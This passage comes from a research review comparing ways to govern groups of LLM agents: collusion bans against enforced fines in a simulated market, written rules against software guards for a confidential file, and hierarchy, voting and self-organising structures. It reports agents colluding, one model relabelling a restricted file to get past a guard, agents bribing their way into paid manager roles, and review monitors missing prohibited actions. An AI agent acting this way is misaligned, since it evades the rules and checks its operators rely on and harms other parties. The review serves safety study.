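| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
| All runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Enforcement lowered the mean tier in all six configurations. If it had no effect, all six would move in the same direction only about 3% of the time (2 in 64), the strongest result this test can give with six configurations. The ban had no reliable effect. The mean tier fell with two Grok-4 Fast agents and rose with two GPT-5 Mini agents, and some of that variation is probably chance.

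Enforcement reduced collusion, but nearly a quarter of the runs still ended in the top two tiers. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, an average of nearly five fines per run. Agents must often have kept dividing the market after a penalty, or stopped and later started again.

The designers also refined the enforcement more than the ban. They tried several versions of the fines and credits, dropped those that didn't reduce severe collusion, and checked the best ones on another family of models. They then collected new runs for the final comparison, which guards against choosing a version that had done well by luck. But they compared this tuned system with a single fixed wording of the ban, so the experiment doesn't show how well the best possible ban would work.

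### Written rules and guards for a confidential file

Abdullah X published the other experiment in August 2026, as the first paper from a research programme called POLIS. Its main task is much like the cost-file problem in the joint bid. An agent at an organisation called Alpha has a restricted file and needs a specialist to finish a job. It can use a specialist at Alpha or send the file to one at another organisation, Beta. It may send the file to Beta only if it gets approval or, in some scenarios, removes the sensitive content by an authorised procedure.

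Sending the file to Beta earned 10 points. The internal route's value varied from 10 points down to 2, to make obeying the rule less attractive. Asking for approval always led to an authorised route that was worth 9. The experiment covered six fields of work, such as law and procurement, with four payoff levels and four types of scenario. Each of four models played all 96 combinations, which gave 384 episodes for each set of rules.

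| Rules | Episodes with a violation | Episodes completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 | 332 |
| Short written rule | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 365 |
| Detailed written rule, with the file's original permission | 7 | 359 |
| Guard that checks the file's current label | 22 | 358 |
| Guard that checks the file's original permission | 0 | 367 |

Agents with no rule never sent the file improperly when the internal route's payoff was 10, but they did so in 20.8% of episodes when it was 2. The detailed written rule prevented violations at every payoff level. It also prevented them in a smaller set of difficult cases with three other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, where agents without a rule committed violations in 40.3% of episodes.

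Zero violations in 384 episodes is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%. In a separate test that worded the same tasks in three different ways, agents with the detailed rule committed violations in 1.7% of episodes. The guard that checked the original permission still allowed none.

All 22 violations under the other guard came from a loophole Abdullah X had built into a quarter of the scenarios. An agent could reformat or relabel the file, and the new label would permit sending it to Beta even though the original restriction still applied. In one episode, DeepSeek V3.2 identified that the current policy blocked the more valuable route, then relabelled the file and sent it. DeepSeek accounted for 18 of the 22 violations and Mistral Small 4 for the rest, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 Mini never used the loophole. In the joint bid, the casing firm's agent could do the same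 by copying the costs into a new document without a confidentiality label.

Of the two sets of rules with no violations, only the detailed written rule kept the agents from trying to send the file improperly. Under the guard that checked the original permission, they tried in 51 episodes, slightly more than the 46 in which agents without a rule sent it improperly. The guard therefore blocked the breaches without making the agents less inclined to attempt them. If the guard failed, many of those attempts would presumably succeed.

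A blocked agent could choose another action, and in 44 of the 51 episodes it went on to finish the job safely, while in the other seven it didn't finish. Blocking an action therefore doesn't have to stop the work, at least when the agent has an acceptable alternative. Agents averaged 6.24 points with the written rule and 6.78 with the guard, so the written rule may have made them more cautious than necessary. The difference is only weak evidence of this, because the scores include small deductions that Abdullah X chose, such as one for asking for approval.

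This task is weak evidence about groups of agents because only one agent made decisions. Once it passed the file to a suitable specialist, the software marked the job complete, and no model played the specialist. The agent couldn't collude with other agents or learn from them that breaking the rule was advantageous. The experiment is better evidence about whether a single agent in a larger system will respect a restriction on a file.

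### Why the written rules gave different results

Profit is one possible explanation. A firm in the Cournot market earns about 20% less by competing than by dividing the market, while an agent in the POLIS task gives up only 10% by asking for approval instead of sending the file improperly. The market agents therefore had more to lose by obeying, and they were instructed to maximise profit.

But a written rule can work in a market where collusion pays. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had two agents set prices repeatedly to maximise their long-run profits. Two GPT-5 Mini agents settled on prices 57% above the competitive level. When the researchers added an instruction to avoid collusion, without saying how, prices settled 29% below the competitive level, close to cost. Yet in the Cournot market, the ban had been least successful with GPT-5 Mini.

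Keppo and colleagues ran only five games for each condition, but a change from 57% above to 29% below is too large to dismiss easily. Strangely, the agents gave up almost all their profit, although the instruction required them only to stop colluding. Two agents that cared only about immediate profit had set similarly low prices without the instruction, so the instruction may have led the patient agents to behave like short-sighted ones.

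The same experiment is evidence that repeated play is not the full explanation. Repetition does make collusion easier. Suppose the firms in the Cournot market have divided it between them. A firm that also makes 20 units of its rival's product gains $200 that round and costs the rival $600, but the rival can retaliate in later rounds. An agent can also learn over many rounds that breaking a written ban has no consequences, whereas the POLIS agent had at most six actions in which to find this out. However, the instruction worked in Keppo and colleagues' games even though they could last 1,000 rounds and those with the instruction took an average of 294 rounds to settle.

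Agents' habit of colluding may matter more than the number of rounds. A ban could work less well on an agent that has already recorded a profitable arrangement in its notes than on one that reads the ban before the arrangement forms. The method in *Sticky Collusion* (2026) could test this, because it starts with agents that are already colluding and replays the same saved history under different interventions. In the Cournot experiment, the ban was in the agents' instructions throughout, so it did not have to break an existing habit.

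The amount of detail in a rule doesn't explain the results on its own either. In POLIS, the detailed rule did much better than the short one, but adding the file's original permission raised the number of violations from zero to seven. Keppo and colleagues' simple instruction worked, but the Cournot ban failed even though it described three kinds of prohibited behaviour.

A more plausible explanation is that agents need to know which actions a rule permits. Under the detailed POLIS rule, agents had to use the internal route if it was suitable, and otherwise request approval or use an authorised procedure. The rule also specified that relabelling a file did not remove a restriction. The Cournot ban prohibited specialisation but also instructed each firm to set the quantities that maximised its own profit. Even a competing firm would make 47 units of one product and 27 of the other, so the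 agents had to guess how much specialisation the ban allowed.

Two tests of agents working with software tools fit this explanation. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 broke the policy in more than 98% of the risky cases when it hadn't seen the policy, and in 13% to 15% when it had. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) withheld the facts agents needed to apply the rules, and giving them the rules reduced violations only from 95.3% to 40.7%. The casing firm's agent would be in a similar position if it knew that confidential files needed the owner's approval but not that the pump maker owned the file. The two tests used different tasks, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the missing facts.

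### What the collusion score misses

The two experiments also measured different things. In POLIS, the software could determine exactly whether an agent had sent a forbidden file. The Cournot experiment measured collusion indirectly, from the pattern of production, which can suggest collusion that didn't happen or fail to reveal collusion that did.

For example, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that the firms in Lin and colleagues' experiment often ended up making about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If each firm makes 80 units of the product that costs it less to produce, the total output of each product is 85 units and the price is $57.50. This is below the competitive price of about $63, so buyers benefit, and the firms earn slightly less than they would by competing. But their specialisation is more than 200% above the competitive level, so the run would score as severe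 collusion.

The score can also miss collusion. Suppose the firms keep the competitive split between them but reduce the total output of each product from 73 units to 60. The price rises to $70, as if each firm had a monopoly, and each firm earns about $1,582 instead of $1,444. Specialisation and concentration don't change, so the score would not indicate collusion.

The profits reported for the Cournot experiment don't show whether the ungoverned firms harmed buyers. Together, the two ungoverned firms earned an average of about $79,800 per run, as much as competing firms would earn in about 28 rounds. If the runs lasted 50 rounds, like those of Lin and colleagues, the ungoverned firms earned much less than competing firms would have. They may have divided the market but made too much of each product to profit from it. Profits were even lower with enforcement, but fines would lower them even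 if prices didn't change.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) raises a broader objection to inferring collusion from outcomes. It defines collusion by how the firms would react to one another. In a cartel, for example, a firm that cuts its price can expect its rival to retaliate until the cut is no longer profitable. Neither high prices nor a divided market is enough to show that firms would react this way. Experimenters would have to make one firm break the arrangement and watch what the other did.

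Under the written ban, a firm could therefore stop coordinating with its rival and still specialise, simply because one product was cheaper to make. It would be obeying part of the ban, but its score would hardly change. Enforcement had an advantage because the program checked for specialisation and concentration, the same measures that determined the score. The experiment is good evidence that agents divide a market less when a program fines them for it, but much weaker evidence that enforcement protects buyers. An unclear ban and an indirect score together seem the most likely explanation for the conflict with POLIS, although no experiment has tested this directly.

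### Separating information from enforcement

Neither experiment isolates the effect of enforcement, because both also changed what the agents knew. In the Cournot market, fined firms received notices with advice to "diversify across commodities" and the number of clean rounds they still needed to regain good standing. An agent that followed this advice would have lowered its score even without paying a fine. The written ban provided no such feedback. The experiment did not test the notices and the fines separately.

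In POLIS, the detailed written rule explained that relabelling a file did not lift a restriction. The instructions for the guard that checked labels left this out and told the agent that the guard looked at the file's current policy. The conditions that produced 0 and 22 violations therefore differed in both the information given to the agent and the enforcement. Abdullah X acknowledges this and plans to vary them independently, which is the kind of experiment needed to resolve the conflict.

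A smaller study comes closer to separating the effects of written and enforced rules. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, had two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices for 300 rounds. On an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the agents averaged 0.569 without regulation. A written warning that a regulator was monitoring the market reduced this to 0.242.

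In another condition, the agents received no warning, but software deducted a penalty from their profits when prices stayed high, with larger penalties for larger and longer overcharges. The agents saw only the remaining profit, and their plans contained no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. The index fell to 0.080, although the penalty averaged less than 5% of profit in the last 50 rounds. Enforcement can therefore work without an explanation, probably because it changes which prices the agents find profitable.

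Garra used one model and seven runs per condition, did not directly test the difference between the warning and the penalty, and did not try them together. The result also depended heavily on the agents' ordinary instructions. The figures above come from a prompt instructing agents not to undermine profitability. With a prompt that encouraged them to experiment and mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales, the index was −0.166 without any regulation. Changing the prompt lowered prices more than the penalty did, even though neither prompt mentioned collusion.

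The POLIS test with the shared computing limit instead isolates the effect of information, because the cap was 30 units whether or not the agents knew it. Knowing the cap had small effects on both self-interested agents and those told to maximise everyone's welfare. Self-interested agents that needed less than 30 units asked for exactly 30 in 7 of 256 decisions when they knew the cap, and in none when it was hidden.

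For GPT-4.1 Mini agents with the shared goal, the average efficiency score also fell from 0.96 with the hidden cap to 0.90 with the visible one. Abdullah X found this only after the main analysis, so it needs another test, but it suggests that publishing an enforced rule can lower efficiency. A governance graph's rules and penalties are public by design, and agents might treat a published limit as a target.

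### When the enforcement is unreliable

How well an enforced rule works depends on how reliably violations are caught. *AgentPolicyForge* had three models, none trained for the task, review another agent's proposed actions. They failed to stop 10% to 17% of the prohibited actions, about the same as the violation rate when the acting agent had only read the policy. This comparison slightly favours the acting agent, because it could revise its plans while the reviewers could only accept or reject a fixed proposal. A reviewer trained for the task did better, but adding a second language model as a supervisor doesn't guarantee better compliance than giving the first one clear rules.

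Fixed checks in software can be more dependable when the rule is precise. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that such checks could even help agents complete more tasks, because they blocked forbidden changes to records that would have made the task impossible to finish. This is a stronger benefit than the recoveries in POLIS, where agents could complete most tasks even without a guard. But the software needs the right facts to check against. The POLIS software always had a record of a file's original permission, whereas a guard in the joint bid might have to detect the pump maker's costs in a paraphrase.

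Written rules are also hard for outsiders to verify. The pump maker can't see the instructions that the casing firm gives its agent, so it has little reason to rely on even a very effective written rule unless the casing firm can prove that the agent received it. Keppo and colleagues raise the same problem for regulators, and add that firms may have no incentive to include an instruction that reduces their profit. A guard on the shared project folder would not depend on either company's private instructions. Giving the agents a detailed rule would still make sense, because if they tried to send the file less often, the guard would have fewer chances to miss an attempt.

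## Is hierarchy, voting or self-organisation safer?

No family of designs has proved safer in general. Most direct comparisons measure how well groups complete tasks, and which form of governance does best depends on the model. A few studies measure harm, but their results also depend on the model. No published comparison appears to have given every form the same number of agents, model calls and tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), so some apparent benefits of governance may come from extra computation.

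### Seven historical institutions

Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026), in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, turned seven historical institutions into systems of AI agents. All seven run on the same software, which passes a task between agents according to a written specification. They follow four patterns:

- **Pipeline:** each agent completes one stage and passes the work on, and nobody can send it back. The Qin-Han, Soviet and Mongol systems work this way.
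- **Gated pipeline:** a reviewing agent, called a gate, has to approve the work before it continues. The Tang and US federal systems have gates.
- **Autonomous cluster:** a coordinator divides the task among agents that work in parallel, and a final stage collects the results. This is the Edo system, based on Japan under the shoguns.
- **Consensus:** one agent makes a proposal and the others vote on it. The Athenian system has seven voters and decides by majority.

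In the Tang system, a planning agent drafts a proposal, and the gate can return it for revision. Once the gate approves it, six "ministries" carry out the work. For the joint bid, the casing firm's agent might propose sending the whole cost file to the subcontractor, and the gate could keep returning the proposal until it included only the figures needed to price the tooling. The US system has five gates, and a rejection at any of them ends the task.

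The table gives average scores on two benchmarks. The first number in each cell is for PinchBench, a set of 23 short tasks such as drafting emails and managing calendars. The second is for ClaweBench, which has 104 longer tasks. Both benchmarks give partial credit.

| System | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 31.1% / 45.0% | 21.7% / 47.3% | 63.8% / 20.0% |
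| Qin-Han (pipeline) | 79.5% / 49.8% | 30.2% / 55.0% | 65.3% / 25.4% |
| Soviet (pipeline) | 61.6% / 47.1% | 8.7% / 55.5% | 63.4% / 23.6% |
| Mongol (pipeline) | 59.3% / 46.7% | 67.3% / 51.4% | 46.3% / 23.6% |
| Tang (gated pipeline) | 88.2% / 44.9% | 21.6% / 49.5% | 27.2% / 21.9% |
| US federal (gated pipeline) | 43.0% / 37.9% | 13.0% / 51.5% | 51.1% / 15.7% |
| Edo (cluster) | 83.7% / 42.6% | 12.3% / 47.8% | 87.7% / 16.7% |
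| Athenian (consensus) | 68.4% / 42.5% | 12.9% / 49.8% | 57.9% / 15.9% |

On PinchBench, the Tang system ranked first with MiniMax and last with Gemini. The Athenian system beat a single agent with MiniMax but lost to one with Kimi and with Gemini. On ClaweBench, the Athenian system beat a single agent only with Kimi.

The gate caused some of the Tang system's trouble. With Kimi, it rejected proposals up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks reached the limit of 32 steps without approval. Fei and colleagues call this a gate loop. A gate loop can't explain the low score with Gemini, because the Tang system took about as many steps with Gemini as with MiniMax (5.6 and 5.9 on average).

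The choice of institution mattered much less on ClaweBench, which has longer tasks, than on PinchBench. The gap between the best and worst systems was 57 to 61 percentage points on PinchBench, depending on the model, and 8 to 12 points on ClaweBench. The Qin-Han pipeline was the only system that beat a single agent in all six comparisons, once by 1.5 points. Fei and colleagues ran each combination of model, system and benchmark only once, so another run might change the ranking.

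They describe the governance specification as the only thing that varied, but a specification includes much more than who reports to whom. The systems have one to ten agents, each with its own persona. The Athenian voters include a fiscal conservative and a civil libertarian, and these leanings could easily interfere with managing a calendar. The Qin-Han and Edo systems also have an agent that monitors the others.

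More importantly, the scores measure task success, not safety, so they help predict which systems will get work done but not which would keep the cost file confidential. On benchmarks like these, agents that leaked the file and then priced the tooling correctly could get full marks, while a gate that rightly stopped the leak could lower the score.

### Extra agents or extra computation

With MiniMax, the Tang system used about 92,000 tokens per PinchBench task, while the single agent used about 9,000. A single agent given ten times as many tokens could check its work or try again, and might close much of the performance gap. Earlier research gives some reason to expect this. Smit and colleagues found that debate between agents does not reliably beat simpler methods such as self-consistency, in which one model answers several times and the most common answer is chosen.

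Token use doesn't explain all of the differences in score. With MiniMax, the US system used the most tokens, about 123,000 per task, but scored only 43.0%. With Gemini, the Edo system used fewer tokens than the single agent (216,000 compared with 241,000) and scored 24 points higher. This is the study's best evidence that organisation itself can help, although it comes from a single run on 23 tasks.

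Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, set out to equalise computation. They compared a single agent with four kinds of group:

- **Independent:** agents work alone, and a program joins their answers together without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** a coordinating agent assigns the work and checks the results.
- **Decentralised:** the agents debate with one another until they reach a consensus.
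- **Hybrid:** a coordinator directs the agents, which can also talk to one another.

They tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement with the same tools and, they say, an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. Their other figures are hard to reconcile with equal budgets. They rate the single agent about five times as efficient per token as the hybrid, although the two completed similar shares of tasks (46.6% and 45.2%). If so, the hybrid must have used nearly five times as many tokens. It also averaged 44.3 turns, compared with 7.2 for the single agent.

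If the groups did receive more computation, they used it poorly. On average, decentralised groups completed 47.7% of tasks, centralised groups 46.3% and independent groups 37.0%, but results varied widely between tasks. Centralised groups raised the success rate on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, because several agents could research different parts of a company at once. They lowered it from 56.8% to 28.2% on a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depended on the one before.

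### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues also measured how much each arrangement amplified errors relative to a single agent. The factor was 17.2 for independent groups, 7.8 for decentralised groups, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for centralised groups. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the number of wrong results, so they support a central reviewer less strongly than they appear to. When the researchers compared rates of failed tasks instead, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3.

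The reviewer has even less of an advantage in average success rates. Centralised groups failed 54% of tasks, decentralised groups 52% and a single agent 53%. A coordinator did reduce some kinds of error, such as self-contradiction, which occurred at a rate of 9.1% in centralised groups, 11.5% in decentralised groups and 16.8% in independent groups. The independent groups are a poor guide to voting, since nothing in them compared the agents' answers or chose between them.

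A central agent can also spread an error. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) identifies agents at the hub of a network as a weak point and finds that a few planted errors make a group much more likely to agree on something false. The false consensus tends to persist over further rounds of discussion. If a supervisor believed the false note in the joint bid's folder, it might report the pump maker's supposed approval to every agent as fact. In a debate, the agents might repeat the claim to one another until they all believe it.

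A coordinator doesn't reliably protect against deliberate misuse either. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) found that a coordinator can hide a harmful goal from other agents by giving them only small, separate instructions.

### Corruption under three authority structures

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, measured harm more directly. They had 21 to 28 agents play government institutions, such as a treasury or a parliament, under three authority structures. The "communist" structure concentrated power in a small executive, the "socialist" one had an elected parliament and a planning commission, and the "federal" one separated the executive, legislature and courts. The researchers intended these as simplified templates rather than models of real countries.

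A language model checked the transcripts for abuses of power. The table shows the percentage of runs with at least one clear case of a core offence, such as bribery, fraud or favouritism. Most cells are based on ten runs.

| Model | Concentrated executive | Elected parliament and planning | Separated branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 75% | 30% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 60% |
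| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 80% | 100% |

For every model except Qwen3.5 2B, the structure with an elected parliament had the lowest corruption rate or tied for it. The ranking of the other two structures varied by model, with concentrated power worst for GPT-5 mini and separated branches worst for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The samples are small, however. Claude had 6 corrupt runs in 10 under separated branches and 1 in 10 under another structure, but even a gap at least this large would arise about 6% of the time if the two structures were equally prone to corruption.

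Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that structure matters more than the choice of model, except for models that are corrupt in nearly every run. Their table doesn't support this well. Even without the two largest Qwen models, the corruption rate under a concentrated executive ranges from 10% to 90% depending on the model, a spread of 80 points. For any one model, the rate varies by at most 60 points across the three structures. An operator would have at least as much reason to worry about the model as about the structure.

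The comparison also favours governments with fewer agents and less text, because a single corrupt passage makes the whole run count as corrupt, and a longer transcript has more chances to contain one. The system with separated branches had 28 agents, compared with 21 under the concentrated executive and 23 under the elected parliament. The researchers acknowledge that differences in transcript length can affect the rates.

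When the researchers removed the political labels, GPT-5 mini, the only model they checked, showed broadly the same pattern of failures. They also had people rate 200 passages. The human majority agreed with 82% of the judge's accusations, but the judge missed 26% of the passages that the majority considered corrupt. The measurements are therefore reasonable, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of voting, because the three governments also differ in their economies, institutions and number of agents.

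### Fixed, elected and rotating managers

Earlier simulations of shared resources mostly gave every agent the same role. GovSim, the 2024 fishery simulation by Piatti and colleagues, showed how much communication helps agents avoid exhausting a resource, but it did not compare kinds of leader. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) added a manager to a similar problem.

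Five agents each receive 20 points per round and decide how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally. Each point contributed returns 1.6 points to the group but only 0.32 to the agent that contributed it, so each agent does best by contributing nothing while the others contribute. The manager sees who contributed what and can spend points on rewards and punishments. Each point spent on punishment takes three points from its target.

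Communication probably accounts for most of the increase in contributions that Seyedin and colleagues credit to the manager's power to punish. Grok 3 contributed something in 16% of its turns when the agents had no manager and couldn't talk, in 95% when they could talk but had no manager, and in all of them when they had both. Qwen Plus contributed nothing without either, but contributed in 62% of its turns with communication alone and in 56% to 76% with a manager as well.

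Groups that mixed five models provide a fairer test, because their agents could talk whether or not they had a manager. With an elected manager, agents contributed in 99% to 100% of turns in all six mixtures. Without one, the rate hardly changed in the mixture that left out Qwen, but it fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in the five that included Qwen. A manager appears to help most when a group contains an agent that tends to free-ride. These rates count even a one-point contribution as cooperation, so they are weak evidence of how generous the agents were.

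Fixed managers produced the most cooperation, followed by elected and then rotating ones. Groups of identical models never replaced their manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs in 8.3% of elections. A group of copies has little reason to replace one copy with another, though Seyedin and colleagues present these results as entrenched leadership.

Paying the manager caused a clearer problem. With a salary of 5 points a round, five of the six models made private deals to win or keep the job. Without a salary, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen had done so. In the joint bid, an agent that wanted to coordinate the project could promise the subcontractor access to the cost file in return for its vote. An operator who relies on elections should therefore monitor private messages or limit what a winner can give away. Chen's agents voted on whom to eliminate, so their bad result is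 weak evidence about electing a manager.

### When agents create their own centres

Self-organising groups can be good at getting work done. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) reports that they outperformed designed hierarchies by 14% in tests with 4 to 256 agents, if they had a capable model and a suitable coordination protocol. But those agents shared a mission, whereas Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, studied agents that each tried to maximise their own payoff.

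In the simulation, 30 agents can work alone or join a group under a central agent, called a centre. Any agent can volunteer to found a centre, and members can leave every five rounds. Each group pays a fee of 1 per round, divided equally among its members. An agent that joins someone else's group also loses 0.6 per round because it gives up control. In a group of two, the agent that joined loses 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 per round, more than the fee of 1 it would pay alone. In a group of three it loses about 0.93, so joining becomes worthwhile.

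The centre can exploit any member by taking 0.4 from it per round. An exploited member has to leave at the next opportunity, which leaves fewer agents to share the fee. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues calculated when this loss should deter a selfish centre, assuming that nobody replaces the member who leaves. The game has a 99% chance of continuing after each round, so taking 0.4 for five rounds is worth about 1.96. In a group of seven, the centre would lose about 2.26 in higher fees over the rest of the game if one member left. In a group of eight it would lose only about 1.70, so it would gain by exploiting a member. In theory, then, groups of three to seven can be both worth joining and free of exploitation, and 30 agents would need at least five such groups.

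The researchers ran five pairs of simulations with GPT-6 Luna, the smaller of two OpenAI models in the study. In each pair, one simulation began with all 30 agents under a single centre and the other with all 30 independent. Both then ran under the same rules for 20 periods of five rounds each.

| Outcome | Started under one centre | Started independent |
|---|---|---|
| Periods with at least two groups of three to seven agents | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
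| Share of members' rounds in which the centre exploited them, after the first period | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Share of the total gain from joining groups that went to the centres | 104.4% | 91.9% |

Several centres emerged at some point in all ten simulations, but no arrangement lasted. Groups grew, exploited their members, lost them and formed again. In one simulation, there were at least two groups of the predicted size for ten periods in a row. This count may understate how often power was divided, because it leaves out periods in which all the groups were larger than predicted, such as when there were two groups of 12.

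Centres took most of the benefit under both starting conditions. A share above 100% means the members together ended up worse off than if they had worked alone. This happened in four of the five simulations that started under one centre and in none of those that started with independent agents.

Exploitation was common even though every victim left, probably because centres could replace them. New members could join, and a former member could later regain the option to return. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also gave GPT-6 Sol, the larger model, the same decisions Luna had faced. Sol began exploiting at least one more member in 41.8% of cases, compared with 31.8% for Luna. When only Sol chose to exploit, its explanations mostly stressed that others would replace the members who left, while Luna's stressed the higher fees. Such explanations don't prove why a model acted as it did, but the theory's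 safe group size does depend on an assumption about whether members who leave are replaced.

The simulation did not compare self-organisation with hierarchy, because both starting conditions let agents found and leave centres, and neither included a permanent supervisor or decisions by majority vote. The differences between the two conditions come from only five pairs, and the researchers don't claim statistical significance. The rules also allowed and rewarded exploitation, so the rates are weak evidence of how often agents with ordinary instructions would exploit one another.

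The theory suggests that designers could vary how long members must wait before they can leave. The threat of departure could protect groups of up to 16 if members could leave after every round, but groups of no more than three if they had to wait 20 rounds. A subcontractor contractually tied to the joint bid until the end would get little protection from a right to leave, so it would need other limits on what the coordinating agent can do.

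## Do results from small simulations hold elsewhere?

Most of the experiments described so far put 30 agents or fewer in an invented setting. Their results often don't hold with a different model. They hold better in larger groups, as long as each agent's situation stays much the same. There is hardly any evidence about whether they hold in real use.

### Other models

The safest rule in Chen's benchmark changed from model to model, and so did the ranking of the historical institutions. These changes would matter less if they were predictable, for example from model size. But the few studies that compare larger and smaller models don't show that larger ones always behave better, so experimenters can't assume that the result from a small, cheap model is a worst case.

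In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) compared larger and smaller models in a game. In each round, four agents separately decide whether to request one unit of a resource from a system that can supply two, so three or more requests overload it. An agent gains a point if it requests a unit when there are enough or holds back during an overload, and otherwise loses a point. Groups of larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds. Groups of smaller models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) overloaded it in 53.8%. Agents that decided by coin toss would have overloaded it in only 31.25%.

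This is weak evidence that larger models are worse, because the 43 runs also varied the number of agents, the capacity, the agents' personalities and how randomness was added to their choices. When three agents shared one unit, larger models with a cautious personality overloaded the system in 25% of rounds, about as often as a well-chosen random strategy, while those with an optimistic personality did so in 89%. Even a modest difference in the mix of personalities could therefore explain the 19-point gap between large and small models. The models also differed in age as well as size, since Claude 3 Haiku is much older than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

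The paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. Mori and Johnson sorted the agents into three types by behaviour, and 19 of the 20 agents in the four-agent runs with large models fell into one type. Agents of that type requested a unit during an overload in an average of 20.6% of rounds. But an overload in a group of four takes at least three requests, so with an overload rate of 72.5%, the average across all agents should be at least 54%.

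Comparisons between older and newer models can also mislead, since a model may look safe only because it doesn't follow instructions. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models write strategies for games in which each player gains by leaving others to cooperate. They then turned the strategies into code and had the programs play one another. In the first version of the paper, newer models tended to produce worse outcomes than older ones when told to exploit others. However, Mistral 7B, one of the weakest models tested, wrote much the same strategies whether it was told to exploit or cooperate. A model that ignores an instruction to exploit others will look safe in this test, but it may also ignore a rule meant to protect them.

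The same paper shows how quickly a result can become outdated. In one game, half the group had to contribute to prevent a disaster. GPT-5 Mini did very badly in groups of 16 or more, partly because some of its strategies followed a rota that the other players had no information about. In the paper's revised version, groups using GPT-5.4 Mini did well once about 45% of the strategies came from cooperative instructions. The instructions also changed between versions, so the newer model may not explain all of the improvement.

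Testing each model alone would not solve the problem, because models that look alike individually can behave differently in groups. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) formed groups of 24 copies of one model. The agents met in pairs, chose "her" or "his", and scored points if their choices matched. Groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his", although all four models started with nearly identical preferences. A self-organising convention about what "confidential" means could depend on the model in the same way.

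A result that holds for several models is more likely to hold for an untested one than a result from a single model. In the Cournot market, for example, fines lowered the collusion score for every combination of models tested. But the combinations included only three models, so an operator would still need to test the model it planned to use.

### Larger groups

Chance matters a lot in a small group. In Flint and colleagues' game, a few early choices could lead a small group to settle on either of two words, so repeated runs ended differently. Larger groups settled on the same word more often, and above a certain size they did so every time. That size ranged from 2 to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words. For one pair of words, Llama agents individually preferred one, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other, so a test with five agents would have missed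 the reversal.

A trend seen in small groups can also reverse in larger ones. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) put 2 to 32 copies of a small Llama model in chatrooms. The agents' messages became less alike as groups grew from two to four, but more alike in larger groups.

Small groups can hide a tendency to act alike, too. Suppose each of *N* agents requests a unit with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two agents' choices is *ρ*. Mori and Johnson give the variance of total demand as:

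*variance* = *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

If *p* is one half and the choices are independent, the standard deviation of demand is 1 unit for four agents and 5 units for a hundred. A correlation of 0.1 between choices raises it to only about 1.1 units for four agents, but to 16.5 for a hundred. An experimenter who watched four agents might not notice the correlation, even though it could cause frequent overloads in the larger group.

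Willis and colleagues found that larger groups did much worse. In their simulation, each user chose a model and whether to tell it to be cooperative or selfish, and users tended to copy others who were more successful. Groups of four achieved 57% to 91% of the best possible outcome, depending on the game, while groups of 64 achieved only 4% to 23%.

But the incentives had changed along with the group size. In one of the games, the group doubles every contribution and shares the result equally. In a group of four, a contributor gets back half of what it put in, but in a group of 64 it gets back only about 3%, so it has much more reason to let others contribute. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) instead kept the contributor's return at 40% for every group size. Its main results largely held in groups of three, four and six, although one effect may have weakened in groups of six.

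*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compared groups of three and five agents on a logic puzzle and also found little change. The groups' final scores were 0.789 and 0.798, a difference that could easily be chance. Agents that started with a wrong answer corrected themselves slightly more often in the groups of five (38.7% compared with 35.1%). Groups of three and five are too close in size to support a prediction about a hundred agents.

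Before relying on a small test, an experimenter should therefore ask what else would change as the group grew. If the joint bid took on 20 more subcontractors, each company would have a smaller share of the profit and less to lose if a leak ruined the bid. A test with three companies would overestimate how cautious the larger group would be, unless it gave each agent a share as small as it would have in that group.

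### Forecasting how a minority shifts a group

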